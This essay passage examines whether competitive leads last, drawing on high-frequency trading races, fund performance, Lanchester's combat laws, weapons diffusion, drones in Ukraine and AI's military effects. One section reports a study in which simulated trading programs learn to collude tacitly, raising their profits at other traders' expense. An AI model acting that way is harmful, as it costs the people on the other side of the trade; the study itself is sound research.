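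Narayanan and Kapoor count AI tools as part of human ability, so the prediction could also come true without being very reassuring. The researchers prevented the debaters and canvassers from pasting in text, to keep AI-written replies out of their messages. A canvasser who could send a chatbot's replies might do as well as the chatbot alone. AI would then not outperform trained humans, but the people being persuaded would be no better protected.

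## Do leads last in financial trading?

Experiments on persuasive AI are only a few years old, but computer programs have traded against each other for decades, with real money at stake. In the 1990s, people on trading floors still arranged most deals. Today nearly all trading in shares, currencies and government bonds is electronic, and high-frequency trading firms buy and sell within fractions of a second. These markets provide the longest record of competition between capable automated rivals, and that record shows whether the leaders' profits disappeared as everyone improved.

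### One trade, step by step

Latency is the delay before a computer reacts. Latency arbitrage means profiting from a price difference so obvious that taking it is mainly a contest of speed. Here is one such trade, with invented prices:

1. A trader in New York has a standing offer to sell 1,000 shares at $400.01 each, in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares.
2. In Chicago, the price of futures, which are contracts on the same index, jumps by the equivalent of five cents a share. The fund's shares are now worth about $400.05, but the offer still stands at $400.01.
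3. The news reaches several firms' computers in New York at almost the same moment. The seller sends a message to cancel the offer, and the other firms send orders to buy.
4. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. One buy order arrives eight microseconds (millionths of a second) before the rest and gets all 1,000 shares. The other orders fail, and the cancellation comes too late.
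5. The winner sells the shares for $400.04 each and makes $30.

These firms all had the same information. One of them would have won even if they had all seen the news at the same instant and used identical equipment, because the exchange must put one message first. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this feature of the exchanges for a wasteful race for speed.

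*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarizes a study of how long price gaps lasted between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from a typical gap stayed about the same.

The size of a gap depends on how far the price in Chicago has jumped, not on how quickly someone reacts, so competition didn't reduce the profit. Similarly, if people race to pick up a $10 note from the pavement, faster runners shorten the time it lies there, but the winner still gets $10.

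The firms still have to pay for faster connections. In 2010, a company completed a $300 million cable that cut the round trip for messages between Chicago and the New York area from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, microwave links were faster still. Budish and colleagues estimated that arbitrage between just one pair of investments traded in the two areas offered profits of about $75 million a year.

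### Counting the races

Ordinary market data contain only the orders that succeeded, so they don't show who lost a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2022) uses every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. These messages, about 2.2 billion in all, include failed orders and cancellations that came too late.

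Aquilina and colleagues found an average of 537 races a day for each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been only a handful. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but the exchange's computers happened to process the winner's sooner.

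Races in one company's shares took up a total of about 0.04 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the trading volume. An average race was worth about £2. In about a fifth of races, the winner was showing a loss a second later because the market price had not moved far enough to cover the cost of the trade. Across the whole UK market, the races were worth about £60 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated this to about $5 billion a year for share trading worldwide (range $2.3 to $8.4 billion).

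A few firms won most of the races, and they also lost most of them.

| Firms, ranked by races won | Races won | Races in which the firm was the first loser |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21% | 18% |
| Second | 18% | 27% |
| Third | 15% | 19% |
| Fourth to sixth together | 28% | 22% |
| All others together | 18% | 15% |

Races within the leading group were close to even. The top firm won 54% of the races in which it was either the winner or the first loser. Firms outside the group rarely won. The six leaders took about 80% of the shares bought or sold in races but supplied only 42% of the offers that the winners took, so they gained mainly at the expense of slower traders rather than each other.

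The cost to any one investor is small. Someone who trades £1 million worth of shares outside the races pays about £53 because of them. But the total is substantial for the firms that collect such sums millions of times. That explains how an industry lobbyist could call widespread latency arbitrage a "myth", while the writer Michael Lewis called the market "rigged".

### Does being faster keep paying?

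The London data cover only nine weeks, but *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 high-frequency firms that traded shares in 25 large Swedish companies from 2010 to 2014. The paper measured how quickly each firm could react when another trader accepted one of its offers.

The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10. The top five firms as a whole went from more than 1,280 microseconds in 2010 to nearly the leader's speed in 2014. If profits had depended on the size of the speed lead, the leader's revenue advantage should have almost vanished.

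A firm's revenue depended on how its speed ranked against its rivals'. After adjusting for differences in trading style, Baron and colleagues estimated daily revenues of about 11,000 Swedish kronor for firms outside the top five, 26,000 for those in it, and 51,000 for the fastest. Once they accounted for rank, a firm's speed in microseconds made no significant difference. The fastest firms got to more trading opportunities but didn't earn clearly more per krona traded.

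In high-frequency trading, a tiny difference in ability can decide who gets the whole prize, whereas in engine chess even a large difference may produce nothing but draws.

Something else about better firms might make them both faster and more profitable. To check, Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to firms that kept computers at its data centre. Firms that moved up the speed ranking afterwards improved their results more than firms that moved down. The comparison covered only three moves up and four moves down, so it is suggestive at best.

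The leaders tended to stay ahead. Baron and colleagues measured this with a coefficient that is 1 if firms' relative results carry over completely to the next period and 0 if they don't carry over at all. For revenue, it was 0.24 from day to day and 0.63 from month to month. The monthly figure is higher because good and bad days partly cancel out. The daily figure would imply a monthly one of about 0.87 if each firm's advantage had been constant and its luck independent from day to day. The actual figure is lower, so the firms probably changed places somewhat.

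Over the five years, total revenue rose slightly, and the leading firms' share of it showed no clear trend. New firms entered, but they were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. The cost of speed did not consume all the gains. Several large trading firms reported profits of between 27% and 65% of trading revenue in their public accounts.

Five years is a short record, though. The group of leading firms stayed small, but its members changed. Knight Capital, one of the largest US trading firms, lost more than $440 million in under an hour in August 2012 because of a software error. In 2013 it merged with GETCO, another leading high-frequency firm, and in 2017 a third, Virtu, bought the combined company.

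### Why some profit always remains

Most investors try to work out what a company is worth, not to trade microseconds ahead of their rivals. Economists call a market efficient if prices already reflect everything that anyone could find out. In a perfectly efficient market, the most and least skilled investors would have the same expected return for the same risk, much as perfect chess players would always draw.

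In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that no market can be perfectly efficient if information is costly. If prices reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would pay to gather it, and it would never get into prices. A market can therefore settle only where prices are wrong by enough for traders to recover the cost of the research that corrects them.

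Suppose funds earn a total of £12 million a year from researching the shares of small companies. They split this equally, and each spends £1 million a year on the research. If six funds take part, each earns £2 million and makes £1 million in profit, so more funds join. With 12 funds, each just covers its costs, and a thirteenth would make them all lose money. In reality, the total would also shrink as more funds corrected the prices.

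The 12 funds are level, and none profits from its research. If one fund can do the same research for half the price, perhaps with a better AI system, it makes £500,000 a year. Once every fund can do this, there is room for 24 of them, and the profit is gone again. In this account, rivals with equal costs end up level, but a fund with lower costs makes a profit until others can match them.

### What happens when everyone knows the strategy

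Finance researchers have published many patterns that seem to predict which shares will do well. Shares that have risen over the past year, for instance, have tended to keep rising for some months. Anyone can read about these patterns, so we can use them to test how quickly a lead disappears when its source becomes public.

David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 such patterns in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). Compared with the period that the original researchers had studied, returns were on average 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. With those declines, a strategy that had earned 10% a year would earn 7.4% before publication and 4.2% afterwards.

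Most traders could not have read the research during that interval, so the first fall is an upper estimate of how much of the original return was due to chance. The further fall of 32 percentage points probably came from people reading the papers and trading on them. In the catch-up model described earlier, publication makes copying faster.

The returns did not fall to zero. They held up better for strategies involving shares that are expensive or risky to trade, as Grossman and Stiglitz's argument would suggest. Even a trader who knows how to copy a strategy may find that it costs more to carry out than it earns.

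### Fund managers and luck

If published strategies lose much of their value, a manager who keeps winning must have something that others haven't copied, or be lucky. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French tried to separate the two in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, published in 2010. They used the monthly returns of US share funds from 1984 to 2006 and proceeded as follows:

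1. They estimated how much each fund had earned beyond what its exposure to the market and to well-known types of shares would explain.
2. They subtracted that amount from the fund's returns, which left an imaginary fund with the same ups and downs but no skill.
3. They drew months at random to create a new history for all the imaginary funds, and recorded how good the best and worst of them looked.
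4. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the results with those of the real funds.

If many managers had enough skill to cover their costs, the best real funds should have clearly outperformed the luckiest imaginary ones, but few did. When Fama and French added the funds' fees and expenses back to their returns, they found signs of skill among the very best funds, and signs that the very worst had done worse than bad luck would explain. So some managers can beat the market, but their investors receive little of the gain.

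The paradox of skill is one possible reason, and another is that investors send more money to a manager who does well. Suppose a manager can beat the market by 5% a year with $100 million, but each further $100 million lowers that margin by one percentage point, because large orders move prices. The manager charges a 1% annual fee. Investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $500 million, where it beats the market by 1%, just enough to cover the fee. The manager now collects $5 million a year, and the investors would have done equally well in a cheap index fund. The manager is as skilled as before, but the investors' returns no longer reflect it.

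Baron and colleagues contrast the persistent success of high-frequency firms with the performance of mutual funds, whose past results generally don't predict future results. They also cite evidence of some persistence among hedge funds and private equity funds, which can turn investors away more easily than mutual funds can.

### The Medallion fund

The Medallion fund, run by the US firm Renaissance Technologies, is the usual example of a fund that has beaten the market for a long time. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market*, it earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, or 39% after them. Luck is not a plausible explanation for such returns over three decades. The fund trades automatically, using statistical patterns that its staff keep secret.

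A trader needs only a slight advantage on each trade, like the insurer with thousands of small policies in the section on luck. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-head of Renaissance, as saying, "We're right 50.75 percent of the time". If every trade wins or loses the same amount, a trader who is right that often has about a 52% chance of being ahead after 100 independent trades and a 93% chance after 10,000. A rival who is right 50.25% of the time would also make money, but only a third as much on the same trades.

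Medallion's size is limited, however. At 66% a year, $1 million would grow to $4 trillion in 30 years, but the fund has stayed at about $10 billion for much of its later history. Larger trades would move prices and wipe out its advantage, so it pays out its profits and has long been closed to almost everyone except the firm's staff. Renaissance's bigger funds for outside investors have done much less well.

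Medallion therefore shows that a lead can last for decades, even in a market full of capable rivals with strong reasons to copy it. But Medallion couldn't use its profits to widen that lead because, unlike the self-improving AI systems in the earlier section on lasting leads, it couldn't reinvest them all in what it did best.

### Programs that learn to hold back

The high-frequency firms in London and Stockholm competed fiercely. Programs that learn from experience might instead learn to compete less, to their mutual benefit. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) investigated this with a simulated market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*.

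In their model, a few speculators know what an asset will be worth at the end of each round, while other people trade for unrelated reasons. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of everyone's orders, but can't tell who placed which. A large order from a speculator moves the price towards the asset's true value, which leaves less profit for all the speculators. They would earn most if they all placed small orders, but then any one of them could gain at the others' expense by placing a large one.

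Dou and colleagues gave the speculators' role to programs that learn by trial and error. Although the programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate, they settled on smaller orders in a wide range of conditions and earned more than they would have in normal competition. Prices became less accurate, and trading became more expensive for everyone else.

The programs reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading, they could tell fairly well from the last price whether someone had placed a large order. They learned to place small orders as long as prices moved moderately and to trade aggressively for a while after a large movement, which made it unprofitable for any one of them to deviate by placing a large order.

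If there was a lot of random trading, they held back because of a learning error. These programs keep an estimate of what each kind of order earns and update it after every trade. Leaving aside the effect on later rounds, the rule is

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest profit

where α is the weight given to the latest result. Suppose α is 0.1 and a small order always earns 4. A large order either gains 65 or loses 55, with equal probability, so it earns 5 on average. A program that starts with the correct estimates places a large order. If it loses, its estimate for large orders falls to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 55 = −1. It then switches to small orders and, unless it experiments, never discovers its mistake. If it wins, the estimate rises to 11, which is also wrong, but the program keeps placing large orders and later results correct it. Bad luck therefore leaves a lasting impression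 and good luck doesn't.

Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to their use of the word "collusion" when there is no agreement or intent. The objection is fair as a point about the word, and perhaps about the law, but the other traders in the simulation lose money whatever the behavior is called.

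The speculators in these simulations earn roughly equal profits, as the argument from draws predicts for equal rivals, but they all do so at other people's expense. The arrangement may be fragile when it rests on a learning error that every program shares. A better program could learn that large orders are profitable and take some of the others' profits, much as the attackers in Go exploited a weakness that KataGo could not find by playing itself. The evidence comes only from simulations with a simple learning method, so it doesn't show that trading programs in real markets behave like this.

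### Can language models beat the market?

Dou and colleagues report that leading hedge funds are adopting AI for trading, and that US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses a learning algorithm. Firms that profit from such systems have good reason to keep them secret, so public tests mostly involve general-purpose language models.

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) re-examined several trading strategies based on language models. Earlier tests had reported good results, but usually for a few shares over a short period. When the researchers tested the strategies on more than 100 shares and two decades of prices, most of the advantage disappeared. The strategies took too little risk when the market rose and too much when it fell.

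Tests on past prices also tend to overstate a language model's skill, because its training data may include what happened next. A contest with real money avoids this problem. In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade contracts on cryptocurrencies. By early November, two had made money and four had lost it. But each model had only one account and a little over two weeks, so the ranking is weak evidence of which was the best trader.

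Newer models have since replaced all of these, and a better one might trade profitably. If so, Grossman and Stiglitz's argument suggests that the profit would last only while few others had a similar model. A developer that sells its best model to every fund gives none of them an advantage over the rest, though it may earn a lot from the sales.

### Would different rules produce a tie?

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then hold an auction in which everyone trades at the same price, instead of handling orders one at a time. In the example at the start of this section, the seller would usually have time to cancel the old offer. If not, the firms that wanted the shares would have to outbid each other, which would push the price up to nearly $400.05 and leave the winner almost no profit. Being eight microseconds faster would matter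 only if the news arrived just before an auction, which would happen about one time in 12,500.

Under these rules, equally well-informed firms would come close to a draw. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They point out that the firms now sharing billions of dollars a year have a strong incentive to keep the present system.

Switching to auctions would not change the traders' abilities, but investors on the other side of the trade would benefit from the traders being nearly equal. Under the present rules, each opportunity has become shorter but no less valuable as the rivals' speeds have converged, and firms keep spending to stay in a small group that wins most of the races.

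## Does superior military quality give a lasting advantage?

An army with better weapons may end the competition with a single victory, whereas a trading firm that wins one race by eight microseconds has to win the next one too. How long a military lead lasts is therefore a separate question from what the army gains while ahead. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones launched from lorries deep inside Russia. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) puts the number of strategic aircraft destroyed or damaged at 13 to 41. Russia could start searching lorries within days, but it no longer builds the main types of bomber it lost. The United States, by contrast, was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years but got few concessions from the Soviet Union in that time.

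### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much quality an army needs to make up for smaller numbers. Let A and B be the numbers of soldiers on two sides, and let a and b be the rates at which one soldier on each side puts enemies out of action. If every soldier can aim at any surviving enemy, then

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger product wins if both fight to the end, so

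fighting strength = quality × number²

Under Lanchester's square law, a force outnumbered three to one needs nine times the quality to be equal. Suppose 300 soldiers fight 100. The larger force has three soldiers firing at each enemy, while the smaller has only one for every three enemies, so each soldier in the smaller force faces nine times as much fire as each soldier in the larger one. If both sides were equally good, the 300 would wipe out the 100 and lose only 17.

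Numbers matter less when soldiers fight a series of duels, as they might with swords in a narrow pass. They also matter less when gunners shell an area without aiming at individuals, because a larger force then offers more targets. In these cases strength is quality × number, which is Lanchester's linear law. The outnumbered force needs only three times the quality to match the larger one, and with equal quality the 300 would lose 100 soldiers in wiping out the 100.

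*Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that under these laws, two armies of equal strength both shrink towards nothing and neither wins. Such a tie is very different from a drawn game of chess.

Lanchester assumed a continuous stream of fire. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) points out that missiles and drones come in salvos, which defenders can partly shoot down. For these, the naval officer Wayne Hughes proposed a different equation:

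ships lost = (accurate missiles fired at them − missiles they shoot down) / hits needed to disable a ship

Suppose two ships meet four of the same type. Each carries eight accurate missiles, can shoot down two incoming missiles and is out of action after two hits. If the two ships fire first, the four shoot down eight of the 16 missiles, and the other eight disable them all. If the four fire first, they disable the two. A side that finds the enemy first, and so fires first, can therefore defeat twice as many ships.

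### Do real battles follow the laws?

Analysts have applied Lanchester's equations to Iwo Jima, Kursk, the Ardennes and the war in Ukraine, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025). The best-known success is J. H. Engel's analysis of Iwo Jima, where the square law closely matched the daily number of US troops still in action. But Engel had no daily figures for the Japanese side and chose the values of a and b to fit the battle. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes later tested the basic laws against daily records from both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes. None fitted well, and none did consistently better than the others.

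Historical battles also seem to contradict the square law's prediction that a larger attacking force loses fewer soldiers. Under the law, a commander attacking 100 equally good defenders should lose 27 soldiers with a force of 200, but only 17 with a force of 300. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* cites an analysis of historical land battles in which the attacker's casualties rose with the ratio of attackers to defenders, raised to the power 0.685. By that formula, the extra 100 soldiers would increase losses by about a third. Commanders may send more troops against stronger positions, which could explain part of the pattern, and few real battles continue until one side is wiped out, as the square-law calculation assumes. Lanchester's laws are more useful for showing how numbers and quality might trade off than for predicting who will win.

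### Skill and technology in the 1991 Gulf War

An army's quality includes its skill as well as its weapons. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their forces matters more than their technology. Modern firepower can destroy anything the enemy sees, so soldiers survive by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups while others pin the enemy down with fire, and holding reserves behind the front. An army that does this well offers few targets, even to an enemy with much better weapons.

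Biddle developed part of the argument from the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. In *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996), he asks how 795,000 coalition troops defeated a large army with only 240 dead, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. Advanced tanks alone don't explain it, because the US Marines lost fewer of their 1960s tanks than the Army lost of its modern M1A1s. Bombing hadn't destroyed the Iraqi army beforehand either, since at least 600 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign and fought back.

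In the Battle of 73 Easting, US troops destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind heaps of loose sand, which stood out on the flat desert and didn't stop US shells. Their forward observers also gave no warning of the attack. Analysts had recorded the battle in enough detail to refight it in a computer simulation. They could correct these two mistakes or remove some of the US technology, such as the thermal sights that let tank crews see a target's heat through a sandstorm, or the equipment that gave coalition aircraft control of the air.

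| Iraqi mistakes | US advantages | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed positions and no warning (as in the real battle) | Thermal sights and control of the air | 2 |
| Exposed positions only | Thermal sights and control of the air | About 2 |
| No warning only | Thermal sights and control of the air | 5 |
| Neither | Thermal sights and control of the air | Almost 50 |
| Exposed positions and no warning | Control of the air only | 16 |
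| Exposed positions only | Control of the air only | 39 |
| Exposed positions and no warning | Neither | 40 |

The US force lost more than 70% of its 68 vehicles against a defender who made neither mistake. A tank dug into the ground stays hidden until the attacker comes close, which makes a long-range sight much less useful. The attackers also needed skill. When the simulated US troops arrived strung out instead of in formation, they lost more than 25 vehicles, even though they had all their technology and the Iraqis made both mistakes.

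Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but may hardly change the result of a war between two skilled ones. If so, nearly equal rivals should gain much less from better weapons than the Gulf War suggests.

The political scientist Daryl Press replied that either skill or technology would have been enough. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment beat an Iraqi counterattack without loss. At Wadi Al Batin, M1 tanks won at close range, where their sights gave them less of an advantage. Other critics gave more credit to air power or to the coalition's better knowledge of where each side's forces were. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi Al Batin, the Iraqis shot so poorly that they hit M1s no more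 than about 11 times, but they still knocked out four of the tanks.

Much of this dispute arises because Press was explaining a lopsided victory, while Biddle was explaining why losses were far lower than in earlier lopsided victories. According to the blog post *Biddle* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2006), Biddle's book *Military Power* accepts that coalition technology would probably have won the war however the two sides had used their forces. So his evidence shows that skill can inflict heavy losses on a winning enemy, but not that it can prevent the enemy from winning. His evidence also depends heavily on a simulation. Real manoeuvres at the US Army's training centre in California support his argument, because a resident force with simulated Soviet tanks nearly always beats visiting units with M1A1s, but the resident force has the advantage of fighting on the same ground all year.

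### Three leads in weapons

HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in 1906, was faster than any existing battleship and carried far more heavy guns. It also made Britain's own large fleet of older battleships obsolete. Germany had its first comparable ship in service by 1909. From then on, Britain stayed ahead by building more of these ships than Germany did. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, Britain had 28 of them against Germany's 16. If the ships were equally good, the square law would make the British battle line about three times as strong. The British lost more ships and more than twice as many sailors, but the German fleet returned to port and Britain kept control of the sea routes.

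The US nuclear monopoly lasted from July 1945 to August 1949. Soviet spies in the US programme shortened the monopoly by passing on the design of the plutonium bomb. The two bombs dropped on Japan contributed to its surrender, though historians disagree about how much. But the monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments in Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States had only a few dozen bombs then, and its leaders did not want another war. A more ruthless government with more bombs might have gained much more from the monopoly.

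Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, gave the United States a far longer lead. The F-117 entered service in 1983, and no rival had a stealth fighter in service until China's J-20 in 2017. Opponents found a counter sooner. In 1999, a Serbian crew shot down an F-117 with a missile system from the 1960s, although this did not change the outcome of the war.

| Lead | Time until a rival had its own | What it won |
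|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought* | About 3 years | Little by itself; Britain kept control of the sea with larger numbers |
| Nuclear weapons | 4 years | A part in Japan's surrender; few Soviet concessions |
| Stealth aircraft | About 34 years | Attacks on defended targets with very few losses |

The longest lead in the table, the United States' lead in precision weapons, did not bring the largest gains. These weapons, which guide themselves to a target, helped the United States win quick battlefield victories in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and in Afghanistan in 2001. But Weisiger (2025) points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that the United States could not impose its preferred form of government on either country, and that a lack of military power was not the reason.

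### Why some weapons spread faster than others

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive, and to use them well a navy must train pilots, deck crews and escorts to work together. Few navies have managed it. Nuclear weapons are also expensive but require less reorganisation, so a rich state can adopt them more easily. An innovation that is cheap and requires little reorganisation should spread quickly.

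Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that advanced weapons have become so complex that they are harder to copy than a century ago, despite globalisation and computer hacking. Imperial Germany could match the *Dreadnought*, but they found China struggling to build fighters as good as American ones. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) gives jet engines as an example, since a failure rate of 0.1% is too high for a fighter with only one engine.

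Small shortfalls in quality also add up across a complex machine. If a system has 1,000 essential parts and each works 99.9% of the time, all of them work at once only 37% of the time. Raising each part to 99.99% brings that to 90%. A spy may get the drawings for every part but not the experience needed to make the parts that well. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen," a remark about this kind of knowledge by former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors.

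In the catch-up model, complexity lowers the share of the gap that a follower can close each year. But it did not permanently stop China, which has built several hundred J-20s. Gilli and Gilli's evidence is from 2019, so it is of little use for judging how far behind those aircraft are now.

Scharre (2026), a US defence analyst, expects no repeat of the long American leads in stealth and precision weapons, because drones and AI are now the technologies changing warfare, and affordable versions of both are spreading to small states and armed groups. This is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's argument, because a small drone uses cheap consumer electronics parts, while a stealth fighter needs an engine that only a few companies can make.

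### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine shows how long a military lead lasts when rivals can copy it cheaply. Both sides use first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target using video from the drone's camera. Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Davis cites a report that such drones caused half of Russia's T-90 tank losses.

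The first widespread drones relied on radio, so both armies learned to jam the signal. Russia was then the first to steer them through a long fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone, as *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) describes. Nobody can jam the cable, and the Lowy Institute notes that these drones are also harder to detect. They made Ukraine's supply routes near the front harder to protect. Ukraine built its own, and both sides hung nets over roads and positions.

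Estimates of how quickly one side answers the other vary. Samuel Bendett, a drone analyst quoted by the European security think tank CEPA, puts the cycle of new drones and new defences at two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko says it usually takes a few months but sometimes a few weeks. Defense.info estimates that Russian changes follow Ukrainian innovations by three to six months. Phachulia (2026) writes in *Innovation Under Fire* that development that would normally take years now takes weeks or even days.

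These estimates partly measure different things. A workshop can change a drone's radio frequency in days, but supplying and retraining a whole army takes months. Defense.info also describes Russia as consistently the follower, which doesn't fit the fibre-optic drones. Which side leads seems to depend on the type of equipment.

After more than four years of large-scale war, none of these short leads had given either side a decisive victory. The two armies can copy each other unusually easily because each can examine the other's crashed drones and both buy parts from the same Chinese suppliers. A country whose enemy had no drone industry might keep its lead much longer. A method that works only once can also do damage that lasts for years, as the raid on the bomber bases showed.

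### Could AI restore the value of quality?

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), published in January 2026 by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, suggests that the US military use AI mainly to support large numbers of weapons, deception, more resilient computer systems and "mission command", in which senior officers set goals and local units decide how to reach them.

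The argument about numbers rests on the square law, under which a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report compares 300 excellent autonomous fighter jets with 950 simpler drones. Each jet is nine times as effective as a drone, roughly the advantage that Germany's Me 262 jet had over the American P-51 in 1945. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. The report estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. If each jet cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones would cost about as much as 200 jets.

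This result depends on which of Lanchester's laws applies. Under the linear law, the jets have a strength of 2,700 and the drones 950, so the jets win easily. If a jet costs 4.7 times as much as a drone, buying jets is better under the square law only if one jet is worth more than 22 drones (4.7²) in combat, but under the linear law it has to be worth only about five. Since data from real battles don't clearly fit one law better than the other, the example doesn't show that the cheaper force would win.

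The nine-to-one figure is also uncertain. The RAND researchers treat it as about the best that either side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. The loss ratio at 73 Easting exceeded 100 to one because the Iraqis were not sophisticated opponents. An AI system that was far better at designing weapons might create a similar gap between armies that are now near-peers.

The researchers expect AI to help those who hide as much as those who search. An AI system could coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. No known method can always quickly combine data from many sensors into one picture, so a hider could overwhelm a better-equipped searcher. But a searcher needs only good guesses, and a better AI system may provide them unless the sensors missed something important.

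### Factories, test ranges and data

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute, considers what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at almost any mental task) made good ideas abundant. He says people would still have to test new materials in laboratories, fly prototypes, retool factories and collect battlefield data. The P-51 became a great fighter only after pilots reported that it performed poorly at high altitude and engineers fitted a different engine. Lavelle therefore recommends flexible factories, more test ranges and fast satellite links to every military platform.

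Suppose a new weapon takes three years to design, three to test and four to produce in quantity. An AI system that designs it almost instantly reduces the total from ten years to seven. A rival whose AI needs a year for the design takes eight. The first system is many times faster, but its owner gets the weapon only one year sooner. If the rival's factories need two years instead of four, the rival finishes first, in six years.

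Lavelle assumes that robots will stay clumsy for some time and that testing can't move into simulations. If AI improves robots and makes simulated testing possible, testing and production will take less time, and the lead in AI will matter more. Software-based weapons, such as a new jamming method or a cyberattack, already avoid most of the delay because they don't need new factories.

Armed forces may also be slow to use what their engineers can build. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 Chinese military articles from January 2024 to July 2025. The articles list scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who know little about AI as obstacles, although journal articles may not reflect what Chinese units do. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that institutions, not technology,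 hold back the United States in military AI. If both are right, the state with the best AI models may not have the best AI-equipped army.

Weisiger doubts that AGI would bring an easy victory even to a country that used it well. Opponents avoid being predictable, so any plan against a capable enemy remains a gamble, as the German attack on France in 1940 was. Breaking through a well-prepared defence would still involve heavy losses, and the defender would concentrate on destroying or countering whatever system gave the attacker its advantage. The attacker would then need constant replacements, so the contest would again depend on production. Weisiger adds that much of the benefit of faster decisions would come from AI well short of AGI, so a rival without AGI might already have most of it. These arguments draw on past wars and are strongest if the two sides remain nearly equal in everything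 except AI.

### Could an AI lead overcome nuclear weapons?

A country with nuclear weapons can deter a conventionally stronger enemy as long as some of those weapons would survive a first strike. Weisiger thinks no rational government would try to destroy them all, because weapons are easier to hide than to find and even one that got through could do intolerable harm. Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large AI lead could change this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, experts disagreed about whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means to do great damage.

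To prevent nuclear retaliation, the attacker would need extraordinary reliability. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 37%. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99.9% raises the chance of destroying them all to 90%, which still leaves one chance in ten of nuclear retaliation. But the launchers may share a weakness. If a new way of tracking submarines exposed an entire fleet, or one cyberattack disabled every launch system, the launchers' chances of survival would no longer be independent, and the attacker's prospects could improve suddenly. Like KataGo's blind spots, such a weakness could go unnoticed until an attacker looked for it.

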